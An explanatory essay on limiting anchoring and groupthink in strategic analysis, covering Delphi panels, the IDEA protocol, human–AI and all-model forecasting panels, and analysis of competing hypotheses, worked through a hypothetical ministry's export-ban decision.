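# Human and AI workflows for strategic analysis that limit anchoring and groupthink

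## What strategic analysis requires, and how anchoring and groupthink damage it

Strategic analysis means judging an uncertain situation, and where it is likely to go, so that someone can decide what to do. Governments do it when they assess a rival, firms when they consider a new market, and charitable funders when they choose a problem to spend on. Analysts rarely have decisive evidence, and they usually work in teams, against a deadline, for a reader who wants one answer. Language models, AI systems that produce text on request, can now write them a plausible assessment within minutes.

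Anchoring and groupthink were hazards of strategic analysis before AI models existed. Anchoring occurs when a first number, answer or framing influences a later judgment, even when it deserves little weight. Groupthink occurs when a group's drive towards agreement suppresses doubt and alternatives. The damage each does depends partly on the workflow, meaning the order in which people and machines gather evidence, give their opinions and settle on one.

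### From question to recommendation

In a hypothetical case, a trade ministry buys most of its supply of a battery mineral from one neighbouring state and fears being cut off. An official makes the worry testable by asking whether the neighbour will announce an export ban within the next twelve months. The ministry must decide whether to buy a stockpile now for €40 million. Without one, a ban would cost local manufacturers €100 million. Assuming for simplicity that the stockpile would prevent all of that loss, the expected cost of waiting is €100 million times the probability of a ban, so the ministry should buy if it thinks a ban is more than 40% likely.

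Ten analysts study ministers' speeches, customs data and the neighbour's conduct in earlier disputes. Each forms a view, for example that a ban is 30% likely. At some point each learns what others think from a circulated draft, a meeting, a remark in the corridor or a model's answer. Finally the team settles on one figure and one paragraph for the minister. Someone senior may choose the figure, the group may reach it through discussion, or a fixed rule may set it, such as taking the median. These steps can happen in a different order, and an analyst who reads the draft before thinking about the question never forms a separate view.

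In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate of whether the Soviet Union's satellites would attack Yugoslavia that year. Staff wrote a draft from the agencies' contributions, about twenty specialists reworked it, a Board of National Estimates presided over the near-final text, and a committee of the agencies approved it. The key sentence called an attack "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the Board, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent had about 65% in mind, but his questioner had assumed something far lower. Kent then asked his fellow Board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind, and their figures ran from about 20% to about 80%.

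A phrase that could mean either 20% or 80% doesn't help the minister, because those odds call for opposite decisions. To fix this, Kent made a table that tied words to ranges of odds ("probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points), and he spent years trying to win over colleagues who found it falsely precise. He distinguished matters that are hidden but knowable from those that are unknowable because the other side has not yet decided, and he conceded that the evidence sometimes supports no odds at all. In that case he wanted the analyst to write only "possible".

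When the analyst does give a number, it can be scored against the outcome. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. An analyst who put the ban at 30% scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if no ban comes and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if one does. Nobody invaded Yugoslavia in 1951, so the Board's most relaxed member would have scored 0.04, Kent 0.42 and the most worried member 0.64. These scores are weak evidence of anyone's skill, because it takes many questions to separate skill from luck, and a strategic team may face its biggest question only once.

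### Anchoring

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, who said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number that came up, then moved up or down from that number to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, even though they had all seen that the number was random. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

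Tversky and Kahneman argue that people anchor because they start from an available value and adjust it too little. That value can also come from a person's own partial calculation. They gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result, which was larger for the descending sequence.

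A ban may require the neighbour's cabinet to back it, then lawyers to find a legal basis, and then the treasury to accept the lost revenue. If each step is 70% likely once the previous one has happened, the ban is only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% likely, which is below the ministry's threshold for buying the stockpile. People tend to overestimate the probability of such chains, and Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring on the probability of a single step. An analyst who starts at 70% and adjusts only to 50% is still above the threshold, and so mistakenly recommends spending €40 million.

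Even the form of a question can act as an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to name, for each of several quantities, a value that the true figure had only a 10% chance of lying beyond. A second group then gave odds on those same values. If the form of the question had made no difference, the median odds would have been 9 to 1, but they were 3 to 1. Neither group was well calibrated. Events the first group gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time, and events the second group gave an average chance of 34% happened 26% of the time.

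*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis that pools 2,601 effect sizes from earlier studies, found an average anchoring effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which is large and stays large after correction for publication bias. The effect weakens or disappears when people see a number but don't compare it with the thing they are judging. Analysts do make that comparison when they read a draft answer to their own question, so the draft can anchor them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that readers may also mistake a language model's polished style for reliability. Language models can be anchored too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), seven of eight models gave a text lower marks when the prompt described it as a revision and included a random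 earlier score below the pass mark.

A spun wheel deserves no weight, but advice usually deserves some, so the mere fact that people move towards it is no sign of error. Researchers measure how far they move with the weight of advice, the share of the distance between one's own estimate and the advice that one travels after seeing the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

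Suppose an analyst thinks a ban is 30% likely, reads a draft that puts it at 60%, and revises the estimate to 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 0.67. The new estimate also passes the 40% threshold at which the recommendation changes.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. When two estimates are independent and equally good, the best policy is to go halfway, so on this evidence people usually take too little advice. Bailey and colleagues also warn that because people respond to how good an adviser sounds, they underuse accurate advice from sources that look poor and accept bad advice from sources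 that look good.

Mean weights can mislead, because a mean of 0.3 could describe ten people who each move three-tenths of the way toward the advice, or seven who ignore it and three who adopt it outright. Soll and Larrick raised that concern about the early studies, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. The measure also requires each analyst to make an estimate before reading the draft. Otherwise, nobody can work out how far the draft moved any one of them.

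### Groupthink

Anchoring can affect a person working alone, while groupthink arises within groups. In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis set out to explain how able people came to make some of the worst American decisions of the century, including the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. After reading hundreds of documents, he concluded that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. He thought they do so mainly because they absorb the group's norms and become less critical of its ideas, even in their own thoughts, rather than because they fear punishment.

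Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. The group feels invulnerable, explains away warnings, takes its own morality for granted and holds crude stereotypes of its opponents. Members pressure anyone who doubts, censor themselves and read silence as consent, while a few appoint themselves "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information out. He drew most of these from the Bay of Pigs invasion. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on President Kennedy's staff, set out strong objections in a memorandum but raised only a few timid questions in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took him aside and told him not to push it. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, never passed on the objections of three officials who had learned of the plan. At the most crucial meeting, the president asked the members one by one for their votes but did not call on Schlesinger. President Kennedy, Rusk and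 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, held widely differing assumptions about the invasion they were approving.

Kent's Board had also agreed on paper while its members held different views. A vague phrase hid their disagreement, and asking each member for a number would have exposed it. In the White House, someone would also have had to be willing to say the number aloud.

Janis's account of groupthink has held up better as a description of cases than as a theory of causes. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed the research up to then. The most thorough re-examination (Tetlock and colleagues, 1992) compared ten historical decisions with ideal patterns of good and bad group process. It agreed with Janis's sorting of his seven original cases into five failures and two successes, but found no support for cohesion, which he had thought the most important cause. Faults in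 the group's structure and procedures did predict trouble. The laboratory studies in Esser's review also gave little support for cohesion, but fairly consistent support for the effect of leaders. Groups under directive leaders used less of the available information and proposed fewer solutions, and when such a leader stated a preference early, the group tended to go along.

Aldag's *Groupthink* (2022) is much harsher. He cites a 2000 experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 predictions of the theory. Two came out as predicted, and seven were significant in the opposite direction. Aldag accepts that groups can seek agreement too much but notes that psychologists knew this long before Janis. Declassified papers and memoirs have also given historians reason to put more weight on Kennedy's and Johnson's fear of political losses and less on any wish for harmony.

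For anyone designing a workflow, the most useful finding is that when the leader shows a preference early, the others bring up fewer facts and options. None of those experiments used an AI as the leader, so applying the finding to AI is an analogy, but a model's draft at the top of the agenda is also an early answer with some authority. Janis advised leaders to withhold their preferences at the start, and organisations to have several groups work on the same question under different leaders.

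### Why independence matters

That second piece of advice has a mathematical basis. Suppose that each of n forecasters misses the truth by an error that averages zero and has variance σ² (the average squared size of the miss). Suppose also that the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r, so that r is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The variance of the average forecast adds up n terms for the forecasters' own errors and n(n − 1) terms for the overlaps between pairs:

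$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

Adding forecasters shrinks the (1 − r)/n part of the variance but does not change r, the correlation between their errors. With ten forecasters and r = 0.2, the variance of their average is 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of a single forecaster's. With r = 0.8, it is 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82. If each forecaster typically misses by 20 percentage points, the first team's average misses by about 11 and the second's by about 18. The average of two forecasters with r = 0.2 has a lower variance (0.60) than the average of a thousand with r = 0.8 (0.80).

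Anchoring on a shared draft raises r, the correlation between analysts' errors. Suppose the ministry's ten analysts start with unrelated errors, and all read one draft that is as accurate as any one of them and whose errors are unrelated to theirs. Each gives the draft a weight of two-thirds, like the analyst who went from 30% to 50%. Each analyst's error variance falls from 1 to (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 0.56, so every analyst has improved. But the correlation between any two analysts' errors rises from 0 to 0.8, and the error variance of the team's average rises from 0.10 to 0.46. If the ten had written down their own figures before reading the draft, then averaged it in as an eleventh opinion, the variance of the average would have been 0.09.

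That result assumes the draft is no better than a single analyst. At the same two-thirds weight, the team's average is more accurate than it would be unaided once the draft's error variance is less than a fifth of a single analyst's. So the harm from showing everyone the same draft depends on the draft's quality, and a study that scores people one at a time can miss that harm entirely.

The team is unlikely to notice the damage itself. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people are more confident when their inputs agree, and that redundant inputs agree the most, so redundancy raises confidence while lowering accuracy. If ten analysts all drift to about 50% after reading the same page, the minister will mistake their agreement for ten independent confirmations.

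The formula assumes that the forecasters are equally good, but in a mixed group a simple average can be worse than the best member. It also assumes that errors average out to zero. If every analyst overrates dramatic events, the average will overrate them just as much. Finally, the formula takes r as given, but researchers have to measure r for several language models, or for several people consulting one.

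### Where the views part

People disagree on how to organise strategic analysis. Some rely on structured expert panels, especially the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds with controlled feedback in between. Others rely on structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for making an analyst's hypotheses, assumptions and evidence explicit. A third group would give every analyst an AI assistant, a language model to consult, but leave the final judgment to the analyst. A fourth would let an AI forecaster produce the forecast alone. These groups also disagree on whether people should see AI output before or after forming their own view, and on how far opinions from several models, or from several people using one model, count as independent. Two other disputes are who should settle a conflict between a person and a model, and whether results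 from short, checkable questions carry over to strategic ones like the ministry's.

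## The case for structured expert panels: the Delphi method

Supporters of structured expert panels think that a ministry usually employs people who know enough to judge a rival, but that it loses much of what they know in meetings where the most senior or most talkative person sets the direction. So they would leave the judgment with people and control how those people influence each other. The Delphi method is the oldest and most studied way of doing this.

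Averaging human and machine forecasts helps whenever their errors differ, even if the people are worse forecasters. Someone who spent ten years negotiating with the neighbour's mining officials probably knows things that no public document contains, so their errors are likely to differ from a machine's. The gain shrinks if the ministry's ten analysts talk themselves into one opinion before anyone records their own. Controlling how panel members influence each other therefore matters more than how brilliant any one of them is.

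Norman Dalkey worked on the method at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) divided the material that reaches decision-makers into knowledge, which has strong evidence behind it; speculation, which has almost none; and opinion, which covers the broad area in between. Most strategic judgments are opinion. When opinions are numerical, he noted, the group's median is almost by definition at least as close to the truth as half of the members are, however widely their answers vary. But he also pointed out that a group holds at least as much misinformation as one person does, so the result depends on how the group combines what its members believe.

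### How a Delphi study runs

Dalkey and his colleague Olaf Helmer developed the method in the early 1950s to get the most reliable consensus they could from a group of experts. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the first trial, in which seven experts took the place of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After five questionnaires, they ranged from 167 to 360. The estimates had converged, but nobody could check whether they had become more accurate.

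In the ministry's case, an organiser, usually called the facilitator, would begin by fixing the question: how likely is it, as a percentage, that the neighbour will announce an export ban within twelve months? Asking for a percentage guards against the problem Sherman Kent had with "a serious possibility", a phrase that different people took to mean very different odds.

Each analyst then sends in a figure without seeing anyone else's, so no colleague's number can act as an anchor. The facilitator keeps the names hidden. Dalkey wanted anonymity because the person who talks most has a large influence on a group, and how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. A junior analyst can put the chance of the ban at 80% without openly contradicting the head of department.

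Suppose the ten figures are 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 30, 35, 45, 60 and 80%. The facilitator reports back the median, 30%, and the range that holds the middle half of the answers, 20% to 45%. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the facilitator invites anyone outside that range to defend the answer or reconsider it. In this example, those are the analysts at 10, 15, 60 and 80%. This controlled feedback replaces open discussion, much of which Dalkey regarded as noise, meaning talk that serves personal or departmental interests and doesn't help solve the problem.

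Perhaps the analyst at 80% writes that the neighbour has started hiring export inspectors, which the others didn't know. The second-round estimates are 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 45, 45, 50, 55 and 75%. The median is now 42.5%, above the 40% at which the ministry should buy its stockpile. If nobody had offered new information and all ten had merely moved towards 30%, the minister would have seen the same 30% median with a narrower, more reassuring spread.

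A Delphi exercise needs a stopping rule. Some facilitators fix the number of rounds in advance, some stop when the estimates settle, and many medical studies stop once 70% to 80% of the panel agrees. Requiring agreement is risky because panelists can reach the threshold by conforming. Dalkey preferred to let disagreement stand and use the median of the last round as the group's answer. An analyst who still disagrees then counts as much as anyone else and has no reason to feign agreement.

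### How well it has worked

RAND tested the method in a series of experiments in 1968. Dalkey's team paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate figures that they wouldn't know but could reason about, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, two groups of five alternated between questionnaires and discussion. Each discussion had a randomly chosen leader, and the group listed what it knew and tried several ways to reach an answer. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 of the 20 questions and the discussion group's answer was closer on 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

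Dalkey also reported a study by Campbell, whose graduate students forecast 16 economic indices, some using Delphi and others using any method they liked. The Delphi forecasts were better on 13 indices and the others on 2. Campbell then had the teams meet and agree on some of the answers. The meetings made seven of the Delphi teams' nine answers worse but improved six of the other teams' nine, so meeting helped people who had not yet pooled their knowledge in a more orderly way.

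In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright counted the results of earlier experiments. Delphi groups beat the simple average of individuals' separate answers in 12 studies, lost in 2 and tied in 2. They beat ordinary face-to-face groups in 5 studies, lost in 1 and tied in 2. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. They also warned that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from what Dalkey and Helmer had in mind, which makes it hard to generalise about Delphi. A count of wins also gives a narrow win in a small study the same weight as a large win in a big one.

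*Comparing face to face meetings nominal groups Delphi and prediction markets* (2010) reports a later, larger experiment that further weakens the case for Delphi. In it, 227 people answered ten factual questions, with 11 groups for each method. The methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi matched the face-to-face meetings on eight questions and beat them on two, while prediction markets, in which people bet on the answer, did worse than the meetings on three. However, the researchers chose a task on which group members had no separate knowledge to share. The experiment therefore probably understates what feedback can do on a question like the ministry's, where one analyst knows about the export inspectors and the others may not.

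Delphi's harshest critic was Harold Sackman, who worked at RAND itself. His *Delphi Critique* (1975) found that the Delphi studies of the time did not meet professional standards for psychological tests. Their questionnaires were crude, their organisers rarly said how they had picked the experts, and few checked whether a second panel would give the same answers. Sackman thought that anonymity encouraged hasty, unaccountable judgments and that consensus often merely reflected pressure to move to the middle. He wanted institutions to stop using conventional Delphi until someone had established its scientific basis. Helmer called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack".

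Sackman was right that people ran Delphi studies carelessly, and a panel whose organiser hand-picks its members can still produce a median that looks impressive but has no sound basis. His objection to anonymity is weaker, because an organiser can hide names from the panel while recording who said what, then score each person once the outcome is known. The RAND data partly support his claim that panellists are under pressure to move to the middle, as Dalkey himself acknowledged.

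### Letting people talk: the IDEA protocol

Members of a pure Delphi panel never talk to each other, so it is hard for them to discover that they have read a question differently. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), developed largely by researchers in Australia, adds a discussion but doesn't use it to settle the answer. Hemming describes the steps in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. The organisers recruit a diverse group, each member studies the problem alone and gives a private first estimate, and the facilitator reports the estimates back to the group. The members then discuss the estimates with the facilitator's help and each give a second private estimate, and a formula combines these into the panel's answer.

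The order matters because members make their first estimate before they can influence one another. The second is also private, so a member can still disagree with the head of department after the discussion. The protocol asks for each number in four steps: the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies within the range. Experts who have to consider both ends of the range are less likely to anchor on the first figure that comes to mind. Dalkey used a similar method at RAND when he asked two groups of students for a low, a middle and a high estimate. In one group, feedback improved the median on ten of twenty questions and worsened it on one, the best record of the series.

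*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) reports that the protocol performed well on geopolitical events against both an equally weighted pool of opinions and a prediction market. In another trial, 76 experts and non-experts, randomly divided into eight groups, estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled judgments were almost always better than those of individuals, and the discussion and second round improved the estimates further, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. The protocol therefore has a better record on real future events than most versions of Delphi, though 14 events on one reef is a small sample.

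### Does seeing other people's answers help?

Delphi and IDEA both assume that people's judgments improve when they learn what the others think. This may not hold, because the group median can become a shared anchor.

Feedback helped modestly in the RAND experiments, improving the group's median answer on 89 questions, leaving it unchanged on 80 and making it worse on 51. Dalkey found that how far people moved their answers depended mostly on how far they had started from the median, and only a little on how far they had started from the truth. He called these effects the pull of the median and the pull of the true, and thought the first was much too strong. The spread of answers shrank by more than the errors did, so agreement in the second round was a poorer sign of accuracy than agreement in the first. When the group started close to the truth, revision tended to do harm. Asking people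 to write down their reasons and passing these on to the others did not help.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues made the best-known case against feedback in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions on topics such as Swiss population density and crime, and let them revise their answers over five rounds. Some saw no one else's answers, some saw the average and some saw everybody's. Those who saw others' answers gave increasingly similar estimates and grew more confident, but their collective estimate became no more accurate.

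An identity explains how this can happen while every individual seems to be improving. For n estimates x with mean m, and a true value T:

$$(m - T)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - T)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - m)^2$$

The squared error of a group's mean equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Suppose two people guess 20 and 50 when the truth is 42. Their mean is 35, and its squared error is 49, which is the members' average of 274 minus a variance of 225. They confer and change their guesses to 30 and 40. The members' average squared error falls to 74, but the variance falls to 25, so the squared error of the mean is still 49. The two are also likely to be more confident now, and the truth lies outside the range of their guesses, so a decision-maker who used that range to judge the uncertainty would be worse off than before.

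Becker, Brackbill and Centola reached a more hopeful result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), in which about 1,360 participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a dish of food. In decentralised networks, each person saw the answers of a few others and everyone had equal reach. The group's average became more accurate over successive rounds, even as members' estimates became more alike. In centralised networks, where everybody saw the answer of one central person, the average drifted towards that person's estimate and the error was more likely to grow.

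The decentralised groups improved because members who started closer to the truth revised less, so the others' revisions moved the average towards them. Dalkey had seen the same pattern in 1968, when he divided his students into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts had usually been closer to the truth, so when swingers moved towards the group's average, they pulled it towards the holdouts' answers and usually towards the truth.

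The Zurich students who saw the plain average were also in a group without a leader, so network structure can't explain the whole difference between the two studies. Becker's groups had 40 members, compared with 12 in Zurich, and his sample was far bigger, so he had a better chance of detecting a small improvement. I read the two studies together as evidence that feedback without a dominant member improves the group's average slightly or not at all, and reliably makes the group look more certain than it should.

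 A mechanism that relies on the accurate being stubborn also fails when the stubborn are merely senior.

Dalkey's own remedy was to tell each respondent only where their answer stood among the others, for example higher than 90% of them, without revealing the median. People with unusual answers would still have a reason to reconsider, but no figure to move towards. A facilitator could adopt this at no cost.

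The Good Judgment Project tested a much freer kind of influence on real forecasts. Led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, it competed from 2011 in a geopolitical forecasting tournament set up by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The project randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone or in online teams, whose members shared information and questioned each other's reasoning but still entered their own forecasts. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found that working in teams improved accuracy. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) puts the advantage at 23% after the first year. It also reports that ordinary teams beat the simple average of the crowd by about 10%, which matters more here because the identity above shows how individuals can improve while their average does not.

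The tournament is the best evidence that people can discuss strategic questions openly and gain from it. It is poor evidence for Delphi's anonymity and numbers-only feedback, because the teams worked under neither restriction and could share news as well as opinions. They also had advice on how to disagree productively, no boss, and a published score, whereas a ministry team has a boss and seldom gets a score.

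### Panels that include a model

In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Google researchers Speed and Metwally (2025) propose using a language model to make panels smaller and faster. They combined Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with six senior experts and a facilitator. They first gave Gemini questions from six published expert consensus documents on subjects such as insomnia, concussion and high blood pressure, and told it to use only public evidence from before each consensus. They report that it fully matched the published conclusion on 38 of 40 propositions.

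The number is less reliable than it sounds. Elsewhere in the paper it is 84% of 32 items, and the item-by-item listing has 53 items, of which 46 count as aligned. More importantly, the questions were easy to get right. The human panels had agreed with 52 of the 53 statements, including that doctors should take a structured sleep history and remove a player with suspected concussion from the field. Counting only whether each answer was agree or disagree, Gemini matched the panels on 51 statements, and answering "agree" every time would have matched them on 52.

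Gemini's familiarity with the material could also explain the match. Speed and Metwally restricted the documents it could draw on, but an instruction can't remove what a model learned in training, and all six documents were public before the test. Even without that problem, medical expert panels mostly synthesize published research, so a model that synthesizes the same research should reach the same conclusions. The match doesn't show whether the panels were right. The ministry's question has no settled literature for a model to draw on.

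The second test was cleaner because six sleep specialists gave new answers to the 20 insomnia questions, which Gemini also answered. Gemini took the same side as the panel's majority on 19. On the other, it endorsed a newer class of sleeping pill without reservation because of the short-term results, while the specialists hesitated over the lack of long-term data. The specialists also argued from experience and practicality, which Gemini did not.

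In the third test, the full procedure produced guidance on running and strength training, and the six experts reached some form of consensus on 92% of the 143 running items. That figure depends partly on the judgment of one facilitator, who classified all the answers and could count differing ratings as "conditional" consensus when the reasons seemed compatible. The panel answered only once, without the feedback and revision that define a Delphi study. No panel worked without Gemini for comparison, so the results can't show that the model improved the experts' judgment.

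### Panels made only of models

Others have replaced the human panelists with AI models. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate probabilities for the weak points in an argument that an AI system is safe to release. They gave the copies 40 job descriptions, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. In each round, every copy gave a probability and then saw a summary of the others' answers. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the probabilities fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds.

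They tested the panel on 100 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, all posted after the model's training data ended, and report that it was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. Calibration means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. It is only part of accuracy, because a panel that answered 35% to every question would be perfectly calibrated if 35% of the events happened, but its forecasts would be useless. The simulated experts did give less extreme probabilities than the humans, who in some cases had six months' more news to go on. Better calibration on 100 questions therefore shows little about whether the panel could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

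Barrett and colleagues also gave more weight to copies of the model whose answers changed least between rounds. This makes sense for human panels, because people who hold to their answers tend to know something the others don't. Copies of one model all have the same knowledge. They differ only in their assigned roles and in the randomness of their output, which the researchers increased to vary the answers, so a copy's answer may have stayed steady by chance.

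Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, went further and had GPT-4o-mini play both the facilitator and the experts, who differed in nationality, education and field, in a five-round discussion of the future of generative AI. Across 12 runs, every panel raised geopolitical tension and international collaboration, and 11 raised economic inequality. Bertolotti and Mari take this similarity as a sign that the method is reliable, but one model asked the same opening questions 12 times would probably give similar answers. They did not compare the panels with human experts or later events.

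They also suggest that simulated panels hardly suffer from the bandwagon effect, because no participant has a stronger personality than another. But a panel can also fail because its members share a blind spot from the start, and replacing ten analysts with fifty copies of one model makes that more likely. Both studies used a model that is weak by the standards of late 2026, so they don't show what an all-model panel could now achieve. A better model would still need to be tested on questions with known outcomes, against a single copy of itself and against a plain average of copies that never saw each other's answers.

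## The case for structured analytic techniques

A Delphi facilitator collects estimates and controls who sees them, but each expert still reasons in private. Supporters of structured analytic techniques want to change the reasoning itself. When an analyst relies on experience and intuition and shares only a conclusion, colleagues can only accept or reject it. If the analyst also writes down the rival explanations, evidence and assumptions, colleagues can check each one. A junior analyst who would never tell the head of department that the neighbour isn't bluffing can still ask which evidence favours a bluff over a ban. Anyone reading a model's fluent draft can ask the same question.

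### Where the techniques came from

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, devised the best-known technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, a tribute in a CIA journal, in 1975 he was thinking of leaving operations for a doctorate when a neighbour who ran one of the agency's analytic offices suggested a unit that developed methods for political forecasting. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects a series of internal articles he wrote between 1978 and 1986.

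In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer argues that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, look for evidence that fits it, and stop when they have enough. Much of that evidence would fit other answers just as well. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Heuer calls evidence diagnostic when it helps separate one hypothesis from another. Few people can keep five hypotheses in mind and test each new fact against all of them, so he has analysts do it on paper.

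For years analysts could choose whether to use the techniques. *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* (Mattis, 2016) traces the drive for reform to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the overestimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 then required US agencies to carry out alternative analysis, which challenges the prevailing conclusion. Britain made similar reforms. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes how the techniques became a standard part of training. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* offers them as a remedy for ambiguous information and "the inherent limitations of the human mind". The US government's 2009 manual called the analysis of competing hypotheses highly effective for large amounts of data but, as Mandel and colleagues point out, cited no evidence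 for this.

### Competing hypotheses in a matrix

Heuer's procedure has eight steps. A group with varied backgrounds lists the possible hypotheses, including unlikely ones that nobody has disproved. The analyst then lists the evidence, including assumptions and expected events that haven't happened, and makes a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The analyst fills it in row by row, asking how well each item fits every hypothesis, and deletes items that don't help distinguish between them. Only then, the analyst reads down the columns and tries to disprove each hypothesis. The last three steps are to check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, to report the likelihood of every hypothesis, and to name future events that would show the analysis had gone wrong.

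Suppose the trade ministry considers three hypotheses about the neighbour that supplies its battery mineral. The neighbour will ban exports within a year, it will threaten a ban to get better terms but not impose one (a bluff), or it will do neither and is only reorganising its customs service (routine). The percentages in the table are the analysts' estimates of how likely they would be to see each item if a given hypothesis were true. A minus marks every item below 50%. All the figures are invented.

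| | Ban | Bluff | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour has hired export inspectors | 80% | 20% (−) | 10% (−) |
| It is building its own refinery | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| A minister called the mineral a national treasure | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| It renewed a long supply contract | 40% (−) | 60% | 60% |
| Its budget counts on next year's export revenue | 40% (−) | 60% | 80% |
| Number of inconsistencies | 2 | 1 | 1 |
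| Probability before the evidence, from earlier disputes | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Probability after the evidence, by Bayes' rule | 53% | 30% | 17% |

Under Heuer's rule, the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. The bluff and routine hypotheses tie for first and the ban hypothesis comes last, so the ministry would keep its €40 million.

Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of every item, then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1:

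$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\prod_i P(e_i \mid H)}{\sum_{H'} P(H')\prod_i P(e_i \mid H')}$$

The numerator for the ban is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0184. The numerators for the bluff and routine are 0.0104 and 0.0060, which makes a ban 53% likely. That is above the 40% threshold at which the ministry should buy its stockpile, so the two methods lead to opposite decisions from the same judgments.

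Counting minuses misleads because it ignores how strongly each item weighs against a hypothesis. The inspectors are eight times as likely under a ban as under routine, yet routine gets one minus for them, the same as the ban gets for a renewed contract that would be only slightly surprising. The refinery and the speech get no minuses, so an analyst might delete them as undiagnostic, although together they favour a ban over routine by almost three to one. The count also ignores the starting probabilities. If only 10% of earlier disputes had ended in a ban and 60% in neither a ban nor a threat, the same evidence would make a ban 34% likely and the ministry should not buy, but every mark in the matrix would stay the same.

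Heuer allowed double minuses for strong inconsistencies. Here, giving a double minus to anything below 25% produces a three-way tie. He also conceded that the count yields only a rough ranking, and he told analysts to make the final judgment themselves rather than take it from the matrix. He suggested writing probabilities in the cells when that would help. An analyst who did that would need only the starting probabilities to apply Bayes' rule.

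Heuer gave more weight to inconsistent evidence because consistent evidence can never prove a hypothesis, while one inconsistent fact may be enough to reject it. Mandel and colleagues suspect he misread the philosopher Karl Popper. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but hardly any single fact could refute the claim that a particular government is planning a ban.

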